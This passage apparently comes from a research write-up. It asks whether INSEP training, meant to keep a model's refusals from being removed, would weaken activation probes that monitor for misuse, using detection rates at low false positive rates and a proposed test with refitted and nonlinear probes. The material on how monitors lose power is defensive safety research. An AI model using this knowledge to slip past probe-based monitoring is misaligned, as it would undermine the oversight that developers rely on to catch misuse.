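| Standard, 150 steps | 4.7 | 0.998 | 99% | 83% |
| Extended, 900 steps | 2.7 | 0.996 | 64% | 15% |

The estimates for extended training are probably too pessimistic, because normal distributions that far apart would give an AUROC of only 0.97. But the estimates show how a probe could keep an excellent AUROC and still become much less useful at the low false positive rates that a monitor needs.

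Ordinary traffic could also be harder for the new probe than this test. The harmless prompts were general instructions on quite different topics from the harmful ones, and the probe's direction already separated the two groups at the original model's first layer. This supports Brugere and colleagues' view that the direction mostly reflects topic, which wouldn't help the probe recognize harmless questions about dangerous subjects. However, standard INSEP reduces separability only at the prompt's last token, so a probe that reads every token might be less affected.

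The claim that INSEP would weaken a deployed misuse probe is therefore an inference. To test it, a developer could train one copy of a model with full INSEP and another with only INSEP's losses for refusals and ordinary answers. The developer would then run three monitors on each copy: a probe fitted to the original model, the same kind of probe refitted after training, and a nonlinear probe. The test would measure the share of attacks each monitor catches at a false positive rate of about 0.01 per cent, on traffic that includes disguised attacks and harmless questions about dangerous subjects. If only the old probe fails, the developer can refit it. If the refitted probes also catch fewer attacks on the INSEP copy than on the other copy, the two defences conflict.

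A developer who both releases and hosts a model could avoid the conflict by applying INSEP only to the released copy and running probes only on the hosted one. That would leave the hosted copy's refusals easier to remove if someone stole its weights.
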